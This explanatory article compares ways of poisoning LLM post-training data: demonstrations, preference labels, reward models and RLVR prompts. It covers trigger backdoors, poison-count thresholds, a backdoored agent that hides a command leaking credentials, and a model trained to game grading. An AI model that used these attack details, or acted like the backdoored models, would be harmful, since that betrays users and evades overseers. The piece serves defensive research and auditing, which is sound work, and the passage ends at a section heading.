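# Poisoning reward models, graders and preference data compared with poisoning demonstration data

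## What can be poisoned in post-training?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. An attacker can poison a large language model's data at several stages of training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using two kinds of signal: examples of good responses for the model to imitate, and scores or preferences for it to optimise. Researchers have poisoned both. The two signals differ in how hard they are to poison, and much of the difference depends on who writes the text that the model learns from.

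The classic post-training recipe has three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. They then trained a second model to predict which of several answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, they used the second model's scores to reinforce GPT-3's own answers. The last two steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later recipes keep this order but change the components. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe published with its data and code, added a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule or a test checks the answer.

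Suppose a user asks a model for the monthly repayment on a five-year loan of £12,000, at 6 percent a year charged monthly, and wants the working explained. The correct figure is £231.99. Suppose also that an attacker wants the model to recommend a particular lender whenever loans come up.

### Imitating a demonstration

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor writes a good answer to the loan question. Prompts paired with such answers are demonstration data. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the demonstrated response and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that response. Training minimises

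$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations. It is large when the model gives them low probability, so each training step makes the tokens of the contractor's answer more likely after that prompt. The formula has no term for the answer's quality.

A demonstration poisoner therefore has a great deal of control, because the attacker writes the whole response, including the lender, and training teaches the model to reproduce it token by token. The unwanted text is also visible in the dataset, so a reader or a filter can find it. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 demonstration prompts, few enough for paid reviewers to read.

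### Ranking responses

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people compare answers more easily than they write them. So in the next stage the model produces two answers to the loan question and an annotator marks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

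A reward model learns to turn such pairs into scores. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, is that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means even odds; a gap of 2 means about 88 percent. With $y^+$ for the preferred response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function that converts a gap into a probability, the loss is

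$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

Training a reward model on preference pairs raises the score of the response labeled as better relative to the score of the other. The absolute scores are arbitrary, since adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged.

A preference poisoner in the strict sense ranks answers but does not write them. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) assumes an annotator who contributes prompts and then mislabels a model's answers to them. Flipping a label swaps $y^+$ and $y^-$ in the formula, which teaches the reward model to score the worse answer higher. But this annotator cannot insert the lender's name into an answer, so a false label can reward the name only if the model happens to produce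 it in response to the prompt.

A second annotator who labels the same pair may expose a flipped label. But one odd label is weak evidence of poisoning, because Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. Repeated odd labels on one type of prompt are stronger evidence. Rando and Tramèr also mention the remedy of having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers.

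Human annotators no longer supply all of these labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model. In 125,000 of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model's response is labeled better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, without anyone comparing the two. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. To corrupt those labels, an attacker would have to influence the choice of models or the judge, which a job as an annotator would not allow.

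### Reinforcing the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning the language model becomes the policy, the general term for whatever chooses the actions. It answers the loan question itself, and each answer that it generates during training is a rollout. A grader scores the rollout. In classic RLHF the grader is the reward model, and the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

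The first term is the average score of responses sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model after SFT. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves too far from the reference model can produce poor responses that still score well.

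Rafailov and colleagues give a closed-form solution in which the best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The score therefore scales the probability that the reference model already assigns. A response that the reference model almost never produces needs a much higher score than other responses to become common. In practice it may receive no reward, because the grader scores only what the policy samples.

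An attacker has much less influence at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for it, none with human labels, and the model no longer learns from text written by whoever poisoned the demonstrations or preferences. The attacker can still affect training indirectly, through errors the reward model has absorbed and through poisoned prompts that carry over. Rando and Tramèr assume that such prompts do carry over, because developers may reuse the reward model's prompts. On-policy learning, in which the model learns from the current policy's own rollouts, often removes earlier poison but sometimes amplifies it. Disagreement with a second reward model, trained on separate clean data, would reveal a corrupted grader, provided that some of the test prompts trigger the bad behaviour.

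The algorithms differ in how they turn scores into updates. Best-of-N is the simplest. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sampled 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on these answers with ordinary SFT. It ran this cycle three times. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which the classic studies used, updates the policy from batches of scored rollouts and limits the size of each update. It also needs a value model, a separate network that estimates the expected score.

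*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and measures each reward $r_i$ against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

Suppose the policy answers the loan question eight times and gets the right answer, £231.99, twice. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The two right answers each get an advantage of about +1.73 and become more likely, while the six wrong ones each get about −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy.

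That example needs no reward model, since a rule can compare the final figure with a stored one. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training items as prompts with reference answers. The checker compares answers for mathematics and runs the program in a sandbox for code. Contributors to such a dataset supply no responses, but Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor through the prompts without touching the checker. Recomputing the reference answers would expose false ones, but in this kind of attack the fault is in the prompts, so somebody has to inspect those too.

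GRPO can be run with a trained reward model, as in the original *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and a poisoned reward model could then give it false scores, as it could with PPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning by construction, because it uses no outside preference labels. That holds when GRPO uses an automatic checker instead of a trained reward model.

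It is harder to check by rule whether the explanation of the loan is clear. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the common solution, a rubric that lists explicit criteria. A language-model judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It kept rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify, dropped conventional reward models for the rest, and had the policy act as the rubric-guided judge, with only a small set of human annotations. An annotator has fewer labels to corrupt in such a system, but more depends on whoever writes the rubrics and the judge's instructions. People or an independent judge can check those writers' work by rescoring a sample of rollouts.

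### Learning from pairs without rollouts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same preference pairs but needs neither a separate reward model nor rollouts. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the closed-form solution so that the policy's own probabilities express the reward, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

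$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h^+ - h^-)\big)\big], \qquad h^{\pm} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\pm}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm}\mid x)}$$

The average is over the preference pairs. For each response, $h$ is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as $h$ for the preferred response $y^+$ rises relative to $h$ for the rejected response $y^-$, and the update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

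DPO gives an attacker a more direct route than RLHF, because a flipped label affects the final model without passing through a reward model. An attacker who can also write the responses in a pair is in nearly the same position as one who poisons demonstrations, except that the model learns from the contrast between the two responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO improved a model where further SFT on the preferred responses from the same pairs made it worse. Relabelling a sample of pairs is again the obvious audit, and it has to happen before training because there is no later scoring step in which to catch bad labels.

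### Who can touch what

An outside contributor adds material to a public dataset, or to web pages that a developer later collects. The contributor can write every part of an item, including both responses in a preference pair. Baumgärtner and colleagues study this attacker, who has no control over how the developer uses the data. They found the poisoned pairs hard to detect because the planted responses closely resembled the clean ones. Using separate data for SFT and for the reward model weakened the attack.

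Annotators work inside the collection process, and what they can poison depends on their job. Those who write demonstrations control the response, and those who rank responses control the label and sometimes the prompt. One person may do both, since Ouyang and colleagues drew demonstrations and rankings from the same team of about 40 contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mention that attackers could infiltrate outside contractors to poison fine-tuning data, but add that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning the web.

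An insider can alter more than the training data. The LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists model weights, training data and training infrastructure as the things to protect from secret edits. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim runs an unaltered training procedure on corrupted data, from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the procedure. Contributors and annotators can only poison data. An insider might also change the grader, which would leave more evidence in access records and tamper-proof logs than in any dataset. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also counts foreign powers with hacking skills and misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, and any of them with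 write access to the training code could make the same changes as an insider.

### How researchers measure an attack

Many of these attacks aim to install a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. A backdoor can be universal, working on any request, or narrow, working on a single topic or phrase. The lender example has no trigger in this sense, because the subject of loans is enough to produce the recommendation.

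The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If the attack uses a trigger, these prompts contain it. Accuracy on clean inputs measures how well the model behaves without the trigger, and an attacker wants it to stay normal so that ordinary evaluations don't reveal the attack. Souly and colleagues also test the model on signals that resemble the trigger, to measure how specific the backdoor is to the real one.

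These terms refer to different measurements. Rando and Tramèr measure how often a poisoned reward model scores the human-preferred response higher. "Clean accuracy" in Guo and colleagues measures safety without the trigger, not whether answers to mathematics problems are correct.

The size of an attack has two measures as well. The poison count is the absolute number of training items that the attacker controls, and the poison fraction is their share of the total. Papers take that share of quite different totals:

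| Study | What the attacker poisoned | Count | Stated fraction | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining documents, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 0.00016% | All training tokens |
| Rando and Tramèr | Preference pairs | 212 | 0.5% | Pairs rated for harmlessness |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Preference pairs | 3,500 | 1% | All preference pairs |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Responses reused for SFT | 2,000 | 5.1% | SFT examples |
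| Sanderson and colleagues | Demonstrations | 90 | 2% | Refusal examples only |
| Guo and colleagues | RLVR prompts | 200 | About 2% | 8,000 to 13,000 RLVR items |

The two Baumgärtner rows describe one attack on one dataset. In the other dataset that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, the order is reversed, and the poisoned share is larger for preference pairs (4.6 percent) than for SFT examples (2.3 percent). Sanderson and colleagues' 2 percent is a share of 4,500 refusal examples; as a share of the full SFT set of 24,500 examples, it would be about 0.37 percent. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents make up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model, about twenty times the share in the table, but the attack worked about equally well on that model and the one in the table.

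Counts are easier to compare across studies, but they leave out how often training repeats each item. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes over their data, while Souly and colleagues used one pass in their fine-tuning runs.

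## How much poisoned demonstration data changes a model?

An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), changed a model's behavior with one hundred poisoned examples. The study fine-tuned T5, a family of Google language models, to follow written instructions. One experiment used about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, and poisoned five of the datasets. The hundred poisoned examples, roughly 2 percent of the data, were negative texts with a chosen phrase inserted and a positive label. After training on this data, a 3-billion-parameter model labeled 92.8 percent of negative texts containing the phrase as positive. The test texts came from thirteen tasks outside the training set, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. The reverse attack, which trained the model to treat the phrase as negative,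 reached 81 percent.

The attack also worked with correctly labeled examples, though less well. One hundred of them gave a rate of 55.6 percent, and 400 gave 77.6 percent. A reviewer rechecking the labels would find no errors. For the mislabeled poison, Wan and colleagues tried ranking the training examples by loss, which measures how badly a partly trained model predicts them. Removing the 6.3 percent with the highest loss eliminated half the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest cut the rate to 35.2 percent and lowered validation accuracy by 3 percent. The ranking has to be done early in training. After six passes over the data, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding more than half the dataset.

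A second attack was meant to break the model's output on any task whenever the phrase appeared. On kinds of task that were absent from training, the poisoned models often answered inputs containing the phrase with one or two characters of nonsense. The damage depended on how many training tasks contained poisoned examples, as well as on the number of examples. Wan and colleagues kept the total at 756 poisoned examples and varied how many tasks they came from. When the examples came from two tasks, the phrase lowered test scores by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model. When they came from 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points.

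### Poison that reads well

Users would soon notice a model that answers in single letters. An advertiser, like the lender in the loan example, wants good answers that also mention a product. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), researchers from the University of Maryland and elsewhere had GPT-3.5 write two kinds of poisoned responses. Some worked a brand name into an otherwise helpful answer, and others declined a harmless request and gave a plausible reason. The researchers poisoned between 1 and 10 percent of a 52,000-example dataset (520 to 5,200 examples), without using a trigger, and fine-tuned models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on it. The models mentioned the brand more often as the poisoned fraction rose, even though the test instructions came from a different dataset.

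Poisoning barely changed the fluency of the models' answers. It didn't lower their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, either, but this is weak evidence of stealth because the clean model scored 25.39 percent and guessing among four options gives 25. GPT-4 also rated samples of the training responses, giving clean ones an average of 8.07, poisoned ones with the brand 7.95 and poisoned ones with needless refusals 4.36. A filter based on such ratings could therefore catch many of the refusals but would miss the advertising. A better check for advertising would be to compare how often each brand appears in the dataset with its frequency in similar data.

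The effect of model size depends on the behaviour. Larger models mentioned the brand more, but the middle-sized 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to over-refuse fastest. Wan and colleagues found that 100 mislabeled examples affected a 3-billion-parameter model more than twice as much as a 770-million-parameter one, but in the attack on all tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model was the most robust. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compares 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and concludes that larger ones learn harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data significantly more readily.

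### Count or share?

These early studies mostly added poison to a dataset of fixed size, so the poison count and the poison fraction rose together. Souly and colleagues separated the two in pretraining runs, where 250 poisoned documents made models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

They then ran similar tests on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the requests ended with a trigger. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. In a milder test, where the trigger made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples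 gave a success rate above 80 percent whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest set and less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

For the Llama experiments, a curve fitted to the results was

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the poison count. Setting the success rate to 50 percent gives about 17 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 for one of 100,000. The required count grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$, which is close to not growing at all. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the curve is a description of this range and a poor guide beyond it.

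A likely reason for the pattern is that clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learns about it from the poisoned examples. The experiment's design also favours the result. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of ordinary harmless instructions, which have little to do with refusing.

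The number of poisoned examples needed is also near-constant only under a fixed training recipe. With 1,000 examples in the German test, lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. Poison worked best when it was mixed evenly through the dataset. When it all came first, the clean examples that followed usually removed its effect by the end of the run. Placing it all last worked with 100 or more poisoned examples at a constant learning rate, but failed when the rate declined towards zero, as it does in many real training runs.

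Further fine-tuning on about 100,000 ordinary, clean instructions brought the backdoors' success rate in the poisoned Llama models close to zero, however much poisoned data they had been trained on. Far fewer examples were needed when they contradicted the backdoor behaviour. In the German test, about 100 German questions with English answers brought GPT-3.5-turbo's rate below 30 percent. But a developer needs some idea of what the backdoor does to write such examples, and can't count on clean data containing them by chance. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, also cut the success rate of a backdoor planted during SFT to near zero.

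### Later tests of the count result

Other groups have found similar thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) paired harmful requests containing a trigger with a single word of agreement, so the training data had no harmful answers for a filter to find. The fine-tuned Llama models went on to supply the harmful content themselves. The effect levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples, with datasets of 1,000 or 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 usually gave the word of agreement and stopped. A search for identical one-word replies to requests that the model normally refuses would quickly expose this dataset.

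Near the threshold, an attack's success depends heavily on chance. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports attacks on adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of the whole model. The average success rate rose from 31 percent with 15 poisoned examples to 79 percent with 21, then fell to 69 percent with 22. Each average covers only three runs, and the results varied widely depending on which examples the attacker poisoned.

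Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. One of the better tests so far is *SilentCall*, by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. When the trigger was present, the poisoned model added a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside server, and did not mention it in its reply. Across 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 percent success rate, even where the poison made up almost half the data. Runs commonly reached that rate from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was at least ten times higher than in the tests with language switching or compliance. The model and training method also differed, so the complexity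 of the behaviour may not explain the whole gap.

In the same runs, clean data did affect where the behaviour appeared. Of the 36 successfully poisoned models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 issued the malicious command on at most 2 percent of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. An attacker who uses too much poison is therefore likely to get a model that misbehaves during ordinary testing.

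*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect, in which adding clean data can make a backdoor work when poisoned data alone does not. A copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts with a trigger. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for prompts without the trigger, the trained model answered 72 percent of triggered questions in German and none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

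Their explanation is that in the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can attach the hidden trait to the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists, and the trait never shows. Clean examples of the same task rule that reading out and leave the trigger as the cause. A simple regression model puts this as

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

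Here $L$ is the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$, and adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data raises $L$ above about 0.06. This last result is consistent with the experiments, in which Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

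Number lists are an unusual case because the poison carries no visible sign of German, but Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with poison taken from an existing dataset and in a small image classifier. Unrelated instruction data usually failed to produce the pattern, which fits the results of Souly and colleagues, whose extra clean data was mostly unrelated to the poison. A suspicious batch can seem harmless when a model is trained on it alone but be dangerous in the full mixture, so a defender's test has to include clean data of the same kind.

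The count result does not extend to general damage. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), corrupting part of a model's pretraining data makes it worse at predicting clean text, and the loss of quality grows as a power of the corrupted share. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse at everything still has to corrupt a lot of data.

### What the poisoned models learned to do

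Most of these attacks taught the model a fixed response to a fixed condition: a wrong label, a brand name, gibberish, or a change of language. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the Souly study, describes the study's subject as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The fine-tuning backdoor that unlocked harmful answers was broader, because it let the model use anything it had learned to answer many different requests. That result also fits poorly with Rando and Tramèr's finding that SFT poisoning alone produced no universal backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not show any of their backdoors surviving a complete, realistic post-training process.

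Poisoned demonstrations can also affect behavior they don't show. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmless tasks in which the assistant gamed the grading, under a system prompt that asked for this. When the training mix also included matching clean data, 15.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3 percent before training. The misaligned answers were scattered and had no common aim.

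None of the experiments produced a model that pursues an attacker's goal by different means as circumstances change. The tool-using model of Pallakonda and colleagues comes closest because it hid the extra command it had issued, but it learned to do so by imitating replies in its training data, which came from clean conversations and never mentioned the command. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a LessWrong post, notes that poison cannot make a model scheme if the model is incapable of scheming. Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, so the results set no firm limit on what poison could teach a more capable one.

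A fixed behaviour is also easier to catch. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs, and it flagged every malicious command while wrongly flagging 1.73 percent of legitimate ones. However, they tested it only on identical malicious commands, not on a backdoor whose commands vary.

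## What happens when an annotator poisons preference labels?

Rando and Tramèr measured how much damage an annotator could do just by writing prompts and ranking the answers falsely. Their attacker tries to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, which makes a safety-trained model comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger but refuse as usual without it.

For the attack to work, the false labels have to corrupt the reward model, and training with that reward model then has to change the policy. Rando and Tramèr corrupted the reward model by poisoning only 0.5 percent of the preference pairs, but the policy did not change until they poisoned about 5 percent.

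### The simulated annotator

Hiring annotators was too expensive for the study, so Rando and Tramèr altered preference data that Anthropic had already published. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers talked to a 52-billion-parameter model and tried to provoke harmful replies. At each turn the worker marked the more harmful of the model's two replies, and the dataset lists the other as preferred. The part that Rando and Tramèr poisoned contains about 42,000 of these comparisons.

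The attack is possible because the same worker wrote the prompt and judged the replies. Rando and Tramèr imitated a malicious worker by picking existing pairs at random, adding the trigger to the prompts and swapping the labels, without writing any responses of their own.

Rando and Tramèr used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses, including the poisoned ones. They then added an output layer to the SFT models to make reward models, and finally trained the policies with PPO on the harmlessness prompts.

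### Corrupting the reward model

Each reward model scored about 2,200 test pairs, once with the trigger and once without. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the harmless reply gets the higher score. An unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 73.1 percent without the trigger and 73.3 percent with it, in line with the best results on this dataset at the time. After training on 212 poisoned pairs, its accuracy was 42.5 percent with the trigger but 74.5 percent without it, so the usual accuracy test, run without the trigger, would not have detected the poisoning.

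In one place the paper's text gives these 212 pairs as 0.05 percent of the data, which is a misprint for 0.5 percent. The same sentence gives 4,253 pairs as 10 percent, so the whole dataset has about 42,530 pairs.

The table gives the accuracies in percent. The counts between 212 and 4,253 follow from the size of the dataset.

| Poisoned share | Pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 7B, trigger, most harmful pairs poisoned | 7B, trigger, one topic poisoned | 13B, trigger |
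|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | – | – | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 2,126 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 26.9 | – | 28.4 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. A reward model that exactly reversed its rankings whenever the trigger appeared would score about 26 percent, because it is right about 74 percent of the time without the trigger. With 0.5 percent poison, the reversal was therefore about two-thirds complete, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it came close to complete only at 4 or 5 percent. The policy needed ten times as much poison as the reward model if a reward model counts as broken once it ranks most triggered pairs wrongly, but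 only slightly more if the reversal has to be nearly complete.

Rando and Tramèr also looked at the gap between the two scores in each pair. As the poisoned share grew, the trigger flipped more of the reward model's rankings from correct by a wide margin to wrong by a wide margin. Accuracy alone doesn't show this change in margin, because it counts narrow and wide errors equally.

Choosing which pairs to poison hardly helped. In one variant, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs whose two replies differed most in harmfulness, according to a clean reward model. In another, they poisoned only conversations about murder. They report that both variants performed about as well as poisoning random pairs. The table broadly supports this, although both did worse than random at a 0.5 percent poisoning rate and better at 3 percent. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so differences of a few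 points mean little. Six other triggers, including one of a single token, also gave similar results.

An auditor could look for the attack by counting unusual strings that recur in one annotator's prompts, and would probably find 212 copies of the same trigger. Searching for harmful prompts would not expose the attack, because the crowdworkers' job was to write them.

Relabeling can also work, but the sample must be chosen sensibly. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63 percent of labels. If the workers had swapped every label, agreement would have been 37 percent, and rechecking a hundred pairs would easily show the difference. But if an annotator swaps only one label in eight, agreement across all of that person's work falls by about 3 points, and a reviewer would have to recheck roughly 900 pairs for the drop to exceed two standard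 errors. Grouping the prompts by shared phrases and rechecking each group takes much less work.

### Changing the policy

To test the policies, Rando and Tramèr sampled 224 test prompts at random and had each trained model answer them with and without the trigger. A clean 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so that only the answers could affect the result. As a baseline, they ran PPO with an unpoisoned reward model. The answers were much more harmless than after SFT alone, and adding the trigger made no difference.

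With up to 4 percent of the pairs poisoned (about 1,700), the policies behaved much like the baseline. At 5 percent (about 2,100), the answers to triggered prompts scored far lower in both the 7-billion- and the 13-billion-parameter model, and at 10 percent the effect was stronger. The average score on prompts without the trigger did not fall. At 4 percent, the reward model already ranked about 70 percent of triggered pairs wrongly, but this did not carry over to the policy, whose answers the attacker could neither write nor label.

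Rando and Tramèr compared distributions of scores and did not report an attack success rate. Their threshold is the point where the scores of answers with and without the trigger clearly separate, so it cannot be compared directly with figures from the SFT studies, such as the number of poisoned examples needed for a 50 percent success rate.

In the sample answers in the paper's appendix, the models still declined triggered requests at 4 percent. At 5 percent, the smaller model often complied at length, though some of its answers were confused and one kept repeating a single word. The larger model complied more briefly. At 10 percent, many answers to triggered prompts were just a few words of agreement.

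At a 10 percent poisoning rate, both models answered most of the harmful prompts that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. The clean reward model scored these answers as harmless, so the average score stayed high, but anyone reading a few dozen of them would have noticed the problem. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would therefore do better near the threshold than well above it, at least in this set-up.

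Even the unpoisoned models were poor assistants, and often responded to harmful requests with a confused question instead of a refusal. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training was brittle and could produce useless answers that were very short or very long. They tuned the KL penalty and added examples of such answers to the reward model's data as rejected responses, but this did not fully fix the problem. A better-trained model might need more or less poison.

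### What moved the threshold

Two changes allowed the attack to work with 3 percent of the pairs poisoned. One was to run PPO for two passes over the prompts instead of one. This backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5 percent, although the policy was trained on more poisoned prompts in total (about 2,550 against 2,130). Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoned share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts.

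If the share of poisoned pairs matters, that would be an important difference from SFT, where Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The evidence for this difference is thin. The second pass only repeated the same prompts, and the reward model in that run had also learned from less poison. Rando and Tramèr never changed the size of the dataset while holding the poison count fixed, so their threshold could be 5 percent of any dataset, about 2,100 pairs in any dataset, or something in between. If it is 5 percent, an attacker would need to poison 50,000 pairs in a dataset of a million.

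The other change was to poison only conversations about murder. At a poisoning rate of 3 percent, the backdoor worked well on requests related to murder but only to a limited extent on other harmful requests. An attacker with a narrower aim therefore needs fewer poisoned labels. However, an auditor who compares agreement rates by topic is more likely to notice suspicious labels when they are concentrated on one topic.

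Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness did not change how far the backdoor generalised. Rando and Tramèr had suspected that a model trained only to be harmless might learn to avoid answering. They tested this at a 3 percent poisoning rate, using both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's data for the reward model and for PPO.

Model size did not matter either, but this was a weak test because the two models differed in size by a factor of less than two. *PoisonBench* (2024) covers 22 models and reports that larger ones are not always more resistant to poisoned preference data, and that the effect of size varies by model family. It also reports a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the effect of the attack, which implies that the damage grows steadily as the share increases. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar gradual change in their reward models but a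 fairly sudden one in the policies.

### Was reinforcement needed for a universal backdoor?

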